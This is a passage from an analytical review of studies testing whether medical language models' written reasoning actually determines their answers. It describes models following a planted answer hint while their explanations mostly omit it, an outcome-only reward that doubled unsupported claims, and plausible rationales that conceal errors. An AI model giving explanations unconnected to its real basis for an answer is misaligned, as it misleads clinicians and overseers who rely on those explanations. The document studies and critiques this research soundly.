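Matching words is a crude way to decide whether a chain registers an edit. One of the researchers labelled 150 chains by hand, 122 of which were clear cases. Word matching found 97% of the chains that registered the edit, but only 49% of the chains it flagged had done so, partly because it counted any "does not" as registering a negation. The researchers then had a model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judge whether the reasoning used the edit. This method agreed much better with the hand labels, although it was also weak on negations, and it gave an overall rate of 74.3%. The rates for individual models changed more than the overall rate. HuatuoGPT-o1's fell from 79.5% to 70.9%, and Gemma 2's rose from 75.2% to 82.4%.

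The overall rate therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of word matching. But neither method can detect when a model processes the new fact, treats it as making no difference and leaves it out.

### Whether the edits should have mattered

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible. That figure includes questions the clinicians found ambiguous. One clinician judged that the correct answer had clearly not changed in 88.3% of cases and the other in 61.9%, and they agreed on this in only 60.4%. The stricter clinician considered 26.9% of the edited questions invalid. Some of the automatic edits produce odd sentences, such as one in which a patient "does not present with" the complaint that brought him to the doctor. In about a quarter of the sample, the only edit was an added irrelevant sentence,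 which the decoupling rate doesn't cover.

Still, neither clinician often thought that the edit had clearly changed the answer, so keeping the original answer was usually acceptable. The 72.9% therefore depends on chains not mentioning the edit, which is not always a fault. If a question asks how a drug works, the chain doesn't need to mention that the patient is now 75 instead of 40. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should reflect a clinical change even when the answer should stay the same. That is reasonable for the mountain sickness question, where the chain discussed a disease that was no longer in the question, but less so for a detail that has no bearing on the answer. The decoupling rate counts both cases the same way.

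The 16.6% of edits that changed the answer without appearing in the chain may be more worrying. They account for 85% of all changed answers, and a reader could not tell from those chains that the edit had any effect. Many of these changes were probably errors, since the original answer usually remained defensible. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both considered 10 of them harmful.

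The decoupling rate leaves out the edit that changed the most answers, which was deleting a whole sentence from the question. A deletion adds no new word for the rule to find. The appendix gives flip rates for each kind of edit in the nine open models without reasoning training:

| Edit to the question | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a sentence | 33% | 72% | 44% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 17% | 72% | 29% |
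| Negating a phrase | 3% | 58% | 21% |
| Changing age or sex | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Reversing severity | 4% | 56% | 15% |

In eight of the nine models, deleting a sentence from the question changed the answer 14 to 18 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant one, such as "The patient's cousin recently travelled abroad." These models therefore seem to have used some details in the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model distinguishes edits that matter from edits that don't, but they base this on a score that combines edits to the question with edits to the reasoning chain.

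The deletion figures also have a problem, because it is unclear what the program did with short questions. According to the appendix, it deleted a sentence only from questions with at least three sentences, yet it made this edit in at least 99% of cases. The mountain sickness question, for example, has only one sentence.

The irrelevant sentences changed more answers than negating a symptom did. When a model changes its answer after a negation, it may therefore be reacting mostly to altered text in general rather than to the symptom.

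### Edits that change the correct answer

A more informative test is to edit a question so that its original answer becomes wrong. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions from published rules on drug safety. Many of these rules apply only to some patients, such as those above a certain age or with poor kidney function. In each of 89 pairs of questions, changing one detail about the patient changes whether the rule applies. Experts checked every question.

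On average, the 28 models answered both questions correctly in 20.0% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.3%, and GPT-5 scored 38.2%. The models were better at adding a warning than at dropping one. Their average accuracy was about 58% on questions where the patient's details triggered a rule and 37% on questions where those details meant the rule no longer applied.

Hou and colleagues report that the models' rationales often mentioned the changed detail while the answers kept the earlier safety judgement. The decoupling rate would not count these cases, because the rationale reflects the edit. Yet they are better evidence that the answer did not depend on the stated reasoning than cases where neither the rationale nor the answer changes, because here the answer should have changed.

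The question format may explain some of the failures. Models had to select exactly the right set of options, and when a rule stops applying, the correct answer can become "None of the above". Models tend to avoid that option for reasons that may have little to do with the patient.

### Edited chains and direct answers

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains and let the models continue. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and the largest drop was 4.1 points. They take this as evidence that the chains are decorative, but add that their tests do not show that the chains mislead anyone.

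But accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 1.7 points after the edits, yet cutting its chain short changed 30% of its answers and deleting one step changed 22%. Qwen2.5-14B's results fit the paper's conclusion better. Cutting its chain short changed 17% of its answers and deleting a step changed 5%, while none of the other edits changed more than about 1%.

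The edits were also mild:

- The program changed a number chosen at random, which could be the label in "Step 2".
- It swapped two neighbouring steps.
- It replaced words with synonyms, such as "therefore" with "hence".
- It inserted a general remark, for example that "the order of operations applies here".

None of these edits introduces a medical falsehood or supports a different option. The prompt still contained the original question, and the models could write more reasoning before they answered. The researchers removed the answer from each chain, but if they removed only the final line, the models could still have copied it from a step like Llama's "Acetazolamide is the correct answer".

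In a third test, they compared answers with and without a chain. Across nine open models, the median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with a chain, which they interpret as a sign that the models did not need one. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 points lower with a chain and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower, so writing a chain must have changed at least that share of these models' answers.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a model whose answer changed when it reasoned first. Asked which drug treats acute gout, the model correctly chose colchicine when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote that colchicine works for acute flares and that allopurinol is for long-term prevention, then discussed side effects and chose allopurinol. The reasoning seems to have changed the answer, even though the new answer contradicts what the reasoning says about allopurinol.

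Reasoning does help more recent models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares models with their thinking mode off and on, using MedQA and a harder set of exam questions, MedXpertQA. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | MedQA, off | MedQA, on | MedXpertQA, off | MedXpertQA, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 96.3% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 96.4% | 52.6% | 59.5% |
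| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.1% | 95.1% | 35.9% | 51.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 51.4% |

Models may still write some reasoning in their replies when thinking is switched off, so these gains may understate the value of a chain of thought. Earlier results showed smaller gains. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), asking for a chain of thought raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 2% and barely helped smaller models. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also found only small gains from the thinking mode of Qwen models.

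The finding that reasoning does not beat direct answering therefore seems specific to the small, older models that Xu and colleagues tested. MedQA is still a poor test of reasoning in the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 answers nearly all MedQA questions correctly with thinking off, so reasoning steps can raise its score very little.

### Redacting the facts behind each step

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are larger models that the public uses. They report that redacting a step changed the answer for only about 10% of reasoning steps, and conclude that the steps often do not drive the models' predictions. A later review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), also describes the experiment as redacting reasoning steps.

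For each of 100 MedQA questions, the model wrote up to five steps, each with a reason and a short quotation from the question. The methods and appendix show that the researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" in the question itself and ran the model again without its earlier steps. The test therefore measures whether the answer depends on a fact the model cited, not whether it depends on the written reasoning. Matton and colleagues ran a similar test by removing concepts from MedQA questions.

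The printed example describes a six-month-old boy with light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells. The model's first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers redacted those words, the next sentence still described several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". The hair and blood cells also still pointed to Chédiak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. A model that used every clue would therefore probably give the same answer after the redaction.

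#### How often a redaction helped

Afolabi and colleagues also report that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them. They compare a damage rate, the share of redactions that turned a correct answer wrong, with a rescue rate, the share that turned a wrong answer correct.

| Model | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 8 | 5% | 31% |
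| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 14 | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 11 | 9% | 22% |

The rescue rates are based on only 8, 14 and 11 questions. The difference between the two rates was clearly distinguishable from zero only for ChatGPT-5, and its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 54 percentage points.

The two rates also have different denominators, so a higher rescue rate doesn't mean that redactions helped more often than they hurt. Per 100 questions, ChatGPT-5 lost about 4.6 correct answers (5% of 92) and gained about 2.5 (31% of 8). Claude lost about 9.5 and gained about 2.0, while Gemini lost about 8.0 and gained about 2.4. Redacting a cited fact therefore made all three models less accurate overall. The paper gives Claude's loss of accuracy as 1 point in the text and 8 points in a table. The rates imply a loss of about 7.5 points, so the figure in the table is the right one.

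Some of the rescues may have happened by chance, since a model is probably least certain about the questions it gets wrong. Running the unedited questions again would have shown how many wrong answers become correct without redaction. The researchers acknowledge that the word "[REDACTED]" might itself affect the models and recommend trying a neutral placeholder.

#### Hints and answer positions

Afolabi and colleagues' hint test is better evidence of unfaithful explanations because the new answer is predictable from the hint. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to questions where B was wrong. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 51% of Claude's explanations and none of ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation acknowledged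 the hint.

These explanations were two to four sentences long and appeared in the reply. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have mentioned the hint in earlier reasoning that the researchers did not see, as Young's comparison of chains and replies suggests.

The models rarely followed a subtler cue, in which the correct option was B in all three worked examples. They wrongly chose B on the test question only 1% to 2% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 had often followed a similar pattern in Turpin and colleagues' experiments, so newer models may be less susceptible to it, at least on MedQA.

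### Why exam questions invite answers from memory

Some exam questions can only be answered from memory. The mountain sickness question describes no patient, so a chain of reasoning can help the model recall a fact, but there is no case to work through. MedQA questions do describe patients, but exam writers choose details that point towards a textbook answer, and a model can learn which answers usually go with which details. The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

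Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs that twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, had already seen the questions. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for 26.8% of the questions and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, for 9.3%. A successful reconstruction suggests that the model has seen the question, although it might also have inferred the topic from distinctive options.

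On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. Familiarity with particular questions therefore seems to explain only a small part of their scores, and some of the difference may arise because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. But a model can answer a question from memory without having seen it before, for example if it has learned from other texts that silver hair and recurrent infections are signs of Chédiak–Higashi syndrome.

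When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to recognise the right option or eliminate the others. Some of the fall may instead be due to grading, because a question about the best next step can have several defensible answers without the options, and the model that graded the replies compared them with a single answer key.

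Xu and colleagues report an even more extreme dependence on the options. When they shuffled the order, GPT-4o mini's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. Memorising the answer letters would cause such a drop, but a mistake in matching the shuffled letters to the answer key would produce a similar result. By contrast, the three newer models that Afolabi and colleagues tested still answered between 80% and 92% of the questions correctly when the correct option moved to position B.

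#### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". In one MedQA question, this replaced "Reassurance". They started with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct. Each case still required the same medical reasoning, so they expected a model that reasoned through the cases to score about as well as before.

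All six models did worse, even though the researchers had asked for a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on pattern matching and that the two models trained to reason were the most resilient.

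A model that had memorized the exact answer to a question could still choose "None of the other answers" when that answer was missing. The test is therefore more likely to detect a looser use of memory, in which the model picks the option that best fits the kind of patient described.

But people also find such questions harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. In their own tests of 28 models on MMLU questions, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% when the phrase replaced the correct answer, but hardly changed when it replaced a wrong one, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer before comparing it with the options.

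Choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option, while an ordinary exam question only requires finding the best one. A student who understands the case may still settle for the second-best treatment when the best is not on the list. Bedi and colleagues' results are consistent with models answering from memory, but also with a general reluctance to reject every option. Giving the same 68 questions to doctors would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the format.

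## Results on clinical notes, patient messages and medical studies

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which a frontier model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse on cases from health records. Other researchers have run perturbation tests on hospital records, patients' messages and clinical trials, but nearly all of these tests change facts rather than reasoning steps.

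### What makes real records harder to test

Suppose the patient with the penicillin allergy has a full hospital record instead of a single note. The allergy may appear in the allergy list, in two discharge letters and in a nurse's entry that reads "PCN – rash". An experimenter who searches for "penicillin" will miss the abbreviation, which the model can still use to rule out amoxicillin. If a clinic tested the patient last year and found no allergy, amoxicillin is now the correct answer, even though the old entries remain. According to the review, existing benchmarks do not test whether a model recognises that a later record replaces an earlier one.

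Records also state many facts tentatively. The review cites a study by Du and colleagues of 1,200 clinical documents, in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. If a reasoning step changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a word search would count the step as using the record, even though the record doesn't support it.

Many facts in a patient's record depend on each other. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, state the general rule that after an intervention, a variable should keep its original value only if the intervention cannot affect it through any causal path. If an experimenter edits the kidney function in a patient's record, the drug doses that doctors chose because of it should change too. Otherwise the record describes an implausible patient, and a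 model that gives the edited value little weight may be responding sensibly to the contradiction.

Deleting a fact is just as complicated, because a missing blood test, for example, may mean that the doctors saw no reason to order one because the patient looked well.

Finally, the correct answer for an edited record is unknown. The hospital knows whether the original patient survived, but not whether the same patient would have survived with a faster heartbeat. Survival also rarely depends on a single fact, so the experimenter can often predict only whether the estimated risk of death should rise or fall. A dangerously fast heartbeat, for example, should raise it.

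### Changing one vital sign at a time

*DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of this kind on the records of 1,001 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a database from a hospital in Boston. The researchers removed everything about the intensive-care stay and kept what the doctors knew at admission. They then changed one variable at a time (age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs), which gave 166,731 edited versions. Eight language models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into.

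The researchers graded each vital sign from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to 2 (very high). The change in severity is

$$\Delta s = |s_{\text{edited}}| - |s_{\text{original}}|$$

Raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute moves it from normal to very high, so Δs is 2. A prediction moves in the correct direction if the estimated risk or length of stay rises when Δs is positive and falls when Δs is negative.

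The models received each patient's information both as a full admission note and as a template that listed only the variables under test. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Prediction | Form | Prediction flipped | Correct direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Full note | 4.4% | 67.1% | 62% |
| Death | Template | 21.9% | 87.9% | 84% |
| Length of stay | Full note | 3.4% | 65.2% | 29% |
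| Length of stay | Template | 29.0% | 81.0% | 26% |

Edits flipped about five times as many death predictions when the model saw only the template as when it saw the full note. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the vital signs, so models may give too little weight to important changes. Redundancy could have the same effect, because a note with an edited heart rate of 150 may still describe a comfortable patient with a normal pulse. Some notes may also contain several readings of the same vital sign, since the researchers report 30,895 edits of systolic blood pressure for 1,001 patients, and drawing five values from each of five ranges should give at most 25,025. Editing all the related passages together would distinguish between the two explanations.

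The flip rate alone can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B changed only 1.6% of its death predictions on the templates, where it was 93% accurate. But only 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be just as accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's other scores suggest that it nearly did this. Its estimated risk still moved in the correct direction after 82.4% of the edits, so the vital signs influenced the model, but rarely enough to change its prediction. The length-of-stay predictions depended on the vital signs but were of little use, because their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

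The direction scores may be too high. The edits cover all five ranges about equally, so most probably make a patient with ordinary readings sicker. A model that raised its estimate after any change would then score well, and the study includes no harmless edits for comparison. Some edits also produce impossible patients. The "very low" range for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure figures, runs from 1 to 70, but the diastolic figure stays the same and can end up higher than the systolic one.

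Changing gender or ethnicity had smaller average effects but flipped up to 23% of predictions in some comparisons. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for white patients, Asian and Pacific patients, and women. Ethnicity is hard to class as relevant or irrelevant here because it may help predict how long a hospital keeps a patient, partly because of unequal treatment, without being a medical reason for a longer stay.

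### Masking the evidence that a model cites

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Cedar, a system that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cedar reads the first 18 months of a young patient's diabetes records and estimates the probability of outcomes such as high blood pressure at 24 months. It returns each estimate with written reasoning and a table of supporting values from the record. Of the 70,246 values it cited, 4 did not match the record.

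To find out whether the cited values affected the estimates, the researchers masked parts of 110 patient records and ran Cedar's first stage again. They did this in three ways:

- They masked everything except the cited values. The estimate moved by only 0.05 on average, which they report as a sufficiency of 0.95.
- They masked each cited value separately. This moved the estimate by at least 0.10 for 8% of the values in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1.
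- They masked the ten values that Cedar had ranked as most important. The estimate moved by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

The comparison with random values makes the third result good evidence that the estimates depend on the cited facts as a group. The second and third results together also show why editing one value at a time works badly on medical records. Cedar cited about 29 values per record in type 2 diabetes, and a child's weight or blood sugar usually changes little between visits. Masking only one value at a time would have suggested that more than nine in ten of the cited values hardly mattered. The first result is harder to interpret because 29 values may be a large part of the record. Keeping 29 random values instead would show how much the choice of values matters.

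None of this shows that the estimate depends on the written reasoning. After each masking, Cedar read the altered record afresh and wrote new reasoning. Its output also gives the probability first, then the table of cited values, and the reasoning last, so that the probability survives if the output is cut short. Because a model cannot use text it has not yet written, Cedar's first estimate cannot depend on the reasoning that a doctor reads below it, unless Cedar reasons before it starts this output. A later stage checks the citations and may revise the estimate, so the cited values can also affect the final score then. Cedar's estimates can therefore depend on the facts it cites even if it writes its explanation afterwards.

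Palacios and colleagues also gave two specialists in childhood diabetes the table and the reasoning for 63 cases, without the probability, and asked which prediction this material supported. The doctors named Cedar's prediction in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases. This agreement measures the reasoning's plausibility, which gave little protection against errors. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar got wrong, at least one doctor made the same mistake, and in 24 both did. Palacios and colleagues conclude that a reader cannot detect Cedar's errors from its rationale, although doctors with the full record might have noticed them.

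The rationales may also make the predictions look more complex than they are. In a separate test, the same underlying model was given only the earlier laboratory values and diagnoses that define the outcome, such as past blood pressure readings for high blood pressure. It ranked patients almost as well as Cedar did, scoring 0.79 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it was given everything in the record except that history, it scored 0.67. In a review of Cedar's errors in type 2 diabetes, the researchers found that it mostly carried the last known state forward and failed to anticipate changes.

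### Registering the expected change in advance

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) addresses the missing answer key by fixing the expected change beforehand. The researchers edit one aspect of a cancer case and register how the recommendations should change. The model under test first summarises the case and then makes recommendations, once for the original and once for the edited version. A second model compares the two sets of recommendations with the registered change and gives one of three scores:

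| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| The model acknowledges the edit but leaves its recommendation as it was | 0.5 |
| The model updates its recommendation correctly | 1 |

The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all cases and edits. GPT-5.4 is the usual judge, but Claude Opus 4.7 judges when GPT-5.4 is being tested, because models tend to favour their own output. The method also works for agents that use tools, since an experimenter can edit what a tool returns instead of the case.

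Registering the change prevents experimenters from deciding what counts as correct after seeing the answers. It also makes it harder for a model to score well by changing its advice at random. But the average can hide whether a model used a fact or only mentioned it. A model that acknowledges every edit but acts on none scores 0.5, the same as one that updates correctly for half the edits and misses the rest entirely. The first model's explanations would be much more misleading, because they would cite new facts that made no difference to the advice. Reporting the share of cases in each row would distinguish the two models.

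A score of 0 also has two possible causes. The model may have left the edited fact out of its summary, or included it but not used it. The judge is given only the recommendations, so its score does not distinguish between the two.

### Why a loss of accuracy is not a test of dependence

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of chains of thought on clinical text. It tested 95 models in nine languages on 87 tasks, including classifying diagnoses, extracting information and answering questions. The tasks were based on health records, case reports and online consultations. The models answered each task once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The study compared the accuracy of the two sets of answers but did not edit the reasoning.

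Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and GPT-4o 3.5, while weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points. Reasoning has raised more recent models' scores on medical exams, so they may not show the same losses.

It would be easy to conclude that the models did not use their reasoning, but the result points the other way for at least some answers. If the chain had no effect, the scores would have stayed about the same. Nor does a change in the score reveal how many answers changed. Han and colleagues write the change in accuracy as a difference between two probabilities:

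$$\text{change in accuracy} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

GPT-4o's average score fell from about 44 to about 40. If these were accuracies on a single classification task, reasoning could have corrected anywhere from zero to about 40% of the answers, and the share it changed from right to wrong would be about four percentage points larger. Neither share would include changes from one wrong answer to another.

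Even a complete count of changed answers would not show why they changed. A model may follow a false step, lose track of the question in a long reply, or fail to give its answer in the required format. Format failures probably account for some of the loss, because Wu and colleagues limited one analysis to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when they reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 may also have reasoned before giving its direct answers, even though it was asked for only the final answer.

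Two further analyses suggest where the reasoning goes wrong. Wu and colleagues used software to find the medical concepts in each text and in the chains of four or more models. The loss was smaller when the chain covered more of the text's concepts. Wrong answers were also more common when the chain contained numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. Both findings are correlations, and texts full of laboratory values may just be harder.

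### Irrelevant details in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment. The changes included typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, MIT News). The models' treatment recommendations became inconsistent and less accurate, and the errors tended to reduce the care patients would receive. The effects also differed between male and female patients. Accuracy fell in conversations as well as in single messages.

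Such changes can alter the meaning of a message. A patient who writes that the pain is "maybe getting worse, I'm not sure" has arguably reported something different from one who writes that it is getting worse. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, therefore asked clinicians whether each rewrite changed the right recommendation. The clinicians thought it did, or might, in about 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the kind of rewrite. The researchers removed those cases and measured the models' accuracy on the rest.

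Much of the loss remained. When the patient sounded uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy on one kind of decision fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. Colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on another kind of decision from 78.5% to 67.1%. These results are more convincing than those from a test that only assumes a rewrite is harmless, because clinicians checked the rewrites. The check also suggests that experimenters should have an expert review any rewording they use as a baseline for clinical edits.

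*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to short case descriptions when the patient's gender, the style or the format is changed. Clinicians are a useful comparison but an imperfect standard, because earlier research has linked patients' gender to unequal treatment by doctors. A model that reacted to gender exactly as doctors do would match current practice but fail a robustness test. The paper also warns that some of the formats may obscure or understate clinical information, so a changed recommendation is not necessarily an error.

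Distracting content also lowers models' performance on medical questions. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a benchmark that adds simulated real-world distractions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Developers often try to improve weak medical performance by retrieving relevant documents or training the model further on medical text. Neither method reduced the effect of the distractions, and both sometimes lowered performance further. Retrieval may do this because it adds text, some of which is irrelevant.

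These studies test whether an irrelevant detail changes the answer, and most of them don't examine the model's explanation. When a typo or an anxious tone changes a model's advice, such as whether to stay at home, its explanation will probably not mention that detail, just as the explanation in Matton and colleagues' nursing example left out gender.

### Replacing the documents that a model retrieves

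Some medical systems search for published evidence before they answer, which gives experimenters another place to intervene. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, write a summary with citations, and then answer exam-style questions. After the model had learned from worked examples, they trained one copy further with a reward that depended only on correct answers. That copy's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that were uncited or not supported by their citations rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

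In one case, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes had had a heart attack two years earlier. The model retrieved a guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added from memory that drugs of this class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who trusted the explanation would have greatly overestimated how well the drug prevents major cardiovascular events.

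The researchers trained another copy with a reward that also depended on the claims:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is correct and *r*<sub>faith</sub> is positive. A separate model scores from 0 to 1 how well each claim follows from the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, *r*<sub>faith</sub> is the average score; otherwise it is −0.5. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalise making many searches. Without those two terms, a correct answer with well-supported claims (average 0.9) earns 1.45, and a wrong answer with the same support earns 0.45. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25, less than the well-supported wrong answer. After this training, 4.7% of claims lacked support and accuracy was 75.1%.

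This reward concerns whether a source supports what the model says. To test whether the answers depended on the sources, the researchers replaced everything the model had retrieved with documents for other questions. In another version of the test, they replaced it with a line saying that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal accuracy | Irrelevant documents | Change | Nothing found |
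|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.64% | 61.25% | −8.39 | 57.88% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | −5.18 | 67.75% |
| Reward for supported claims too | 75.12% | 58.50% | −16.62 | 54.63% |

The model trained only on outcomes lost little accuracy, so it evidently answered most questions from memory, whatever it cited. The model with the stricter reward lost three times as much. The exact losses are uncertain because normal accuracy was averaged over the full test sets, while the replacement test was reportedly run on a sample of 800 questions. The two models can still be compared directly on that sample. With irrelevant documents, the model trained only on outcomes scored 69.38% and the one with the stricter reward scored 58.50%.

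A larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model draws better conclusions from evidence. Irrelevant documents can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information, though that can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy fell even further when the search found nothing. The stricter training also penalised unsupported claims, so the model may have learned to avoid definite answers without a source, even when it could have answered correctly from memory. That could be the right behaviour for a medical system, but the system then needs a working search engine. Without one, it was 13 points less accurate than the model that relied on memory.

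The replacement test, like the masking in the diabetes records, changes facts and lets the model write a new summary, so it does not test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Chen and colleagues also note that their training method can enforce support by evidence but cannot ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

### When following the evidence is unsafe

Most of the tests so far treat dependence on a relevant document as desirable. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the document is absurd. They took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with the clinical trials that experts had used to answer it. Throughout each question and its trials, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance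 such as mustard gas. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, contains 809 altered questions.

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that it was uncertain. When a false treatment replaced the real one, the models chose "uncertain" less often with the trials than without them. With the trials, they gave largely the same answers as for the real treatment. Asking them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher on average for false treatments than for real ones.

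The written reasoning rarely contained an objection, though one response said that cocaine would never be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. Some models reinterpreted the object to make it fit, for example by suggesting that a SIM card might be a flat and possibly absorbable material. Others calculated results for the "ladder arm" of a trial without comment. When the prompt included trials of dangerous substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign that anything was wrong. The models became only slightly more cautious when they were also given another model's warning that the evidence was implausible, or their own answer from memory.

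These results are less damning than they first appear, because the questions typically begin "Given these studies", and a reader who reports what the studies found has answered correctly. For made-up words this is probably the best behaviour, since the name of a new drug also looks made up to a model that has never seen it. For mustard gas, however, a careful doctor might report what the trials claim but would add that something must be wrong with them. Mo and colleagues object that the models do not distinguish at all between unfamiliar evidence and plainly dangerous evidence, though they do not prescribe how a model should respond in every case.

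This complicates scoring models on how closely they follow a document, because a dangerous answer can score well. If a model reported a benefit from mustard gas and cited a doctored trial, its claim would count as well supported under the measures in *MedAgent-R1*. The model would also pass a counterfactual test if it changed its answer when someone changed the trial's result. Its chain of thought might even be faithful, if it showed that the model had relied on the trial.

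The same problem could arise with the antibiotic if a retrieved document wrongly stated that amoxicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy. The model should rely on the record for the patient's allergy, because it has no other way of knowing about it, but it should use what it learned in training to question the document. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which edits the model should follow and which it should question. A single score for dependence on the prompt would combine both kinds of edit.

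### How few tests edit steps written from real records

None of the studies of records described above edits a written reasoning step while leaving the record unchanged. Xu and colleagues edited steps, but on exam questions. As of October 2026, the review of clinical benchmarks had found no study that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed on free-text records covering a patient's care over time. It listed one medical study as removing steps, by Afolabi and colleagues, but that study redacted facts from exam questions instead. The review may have missed other work because a single reviewer selected the sources and kept no complete log of the searches.

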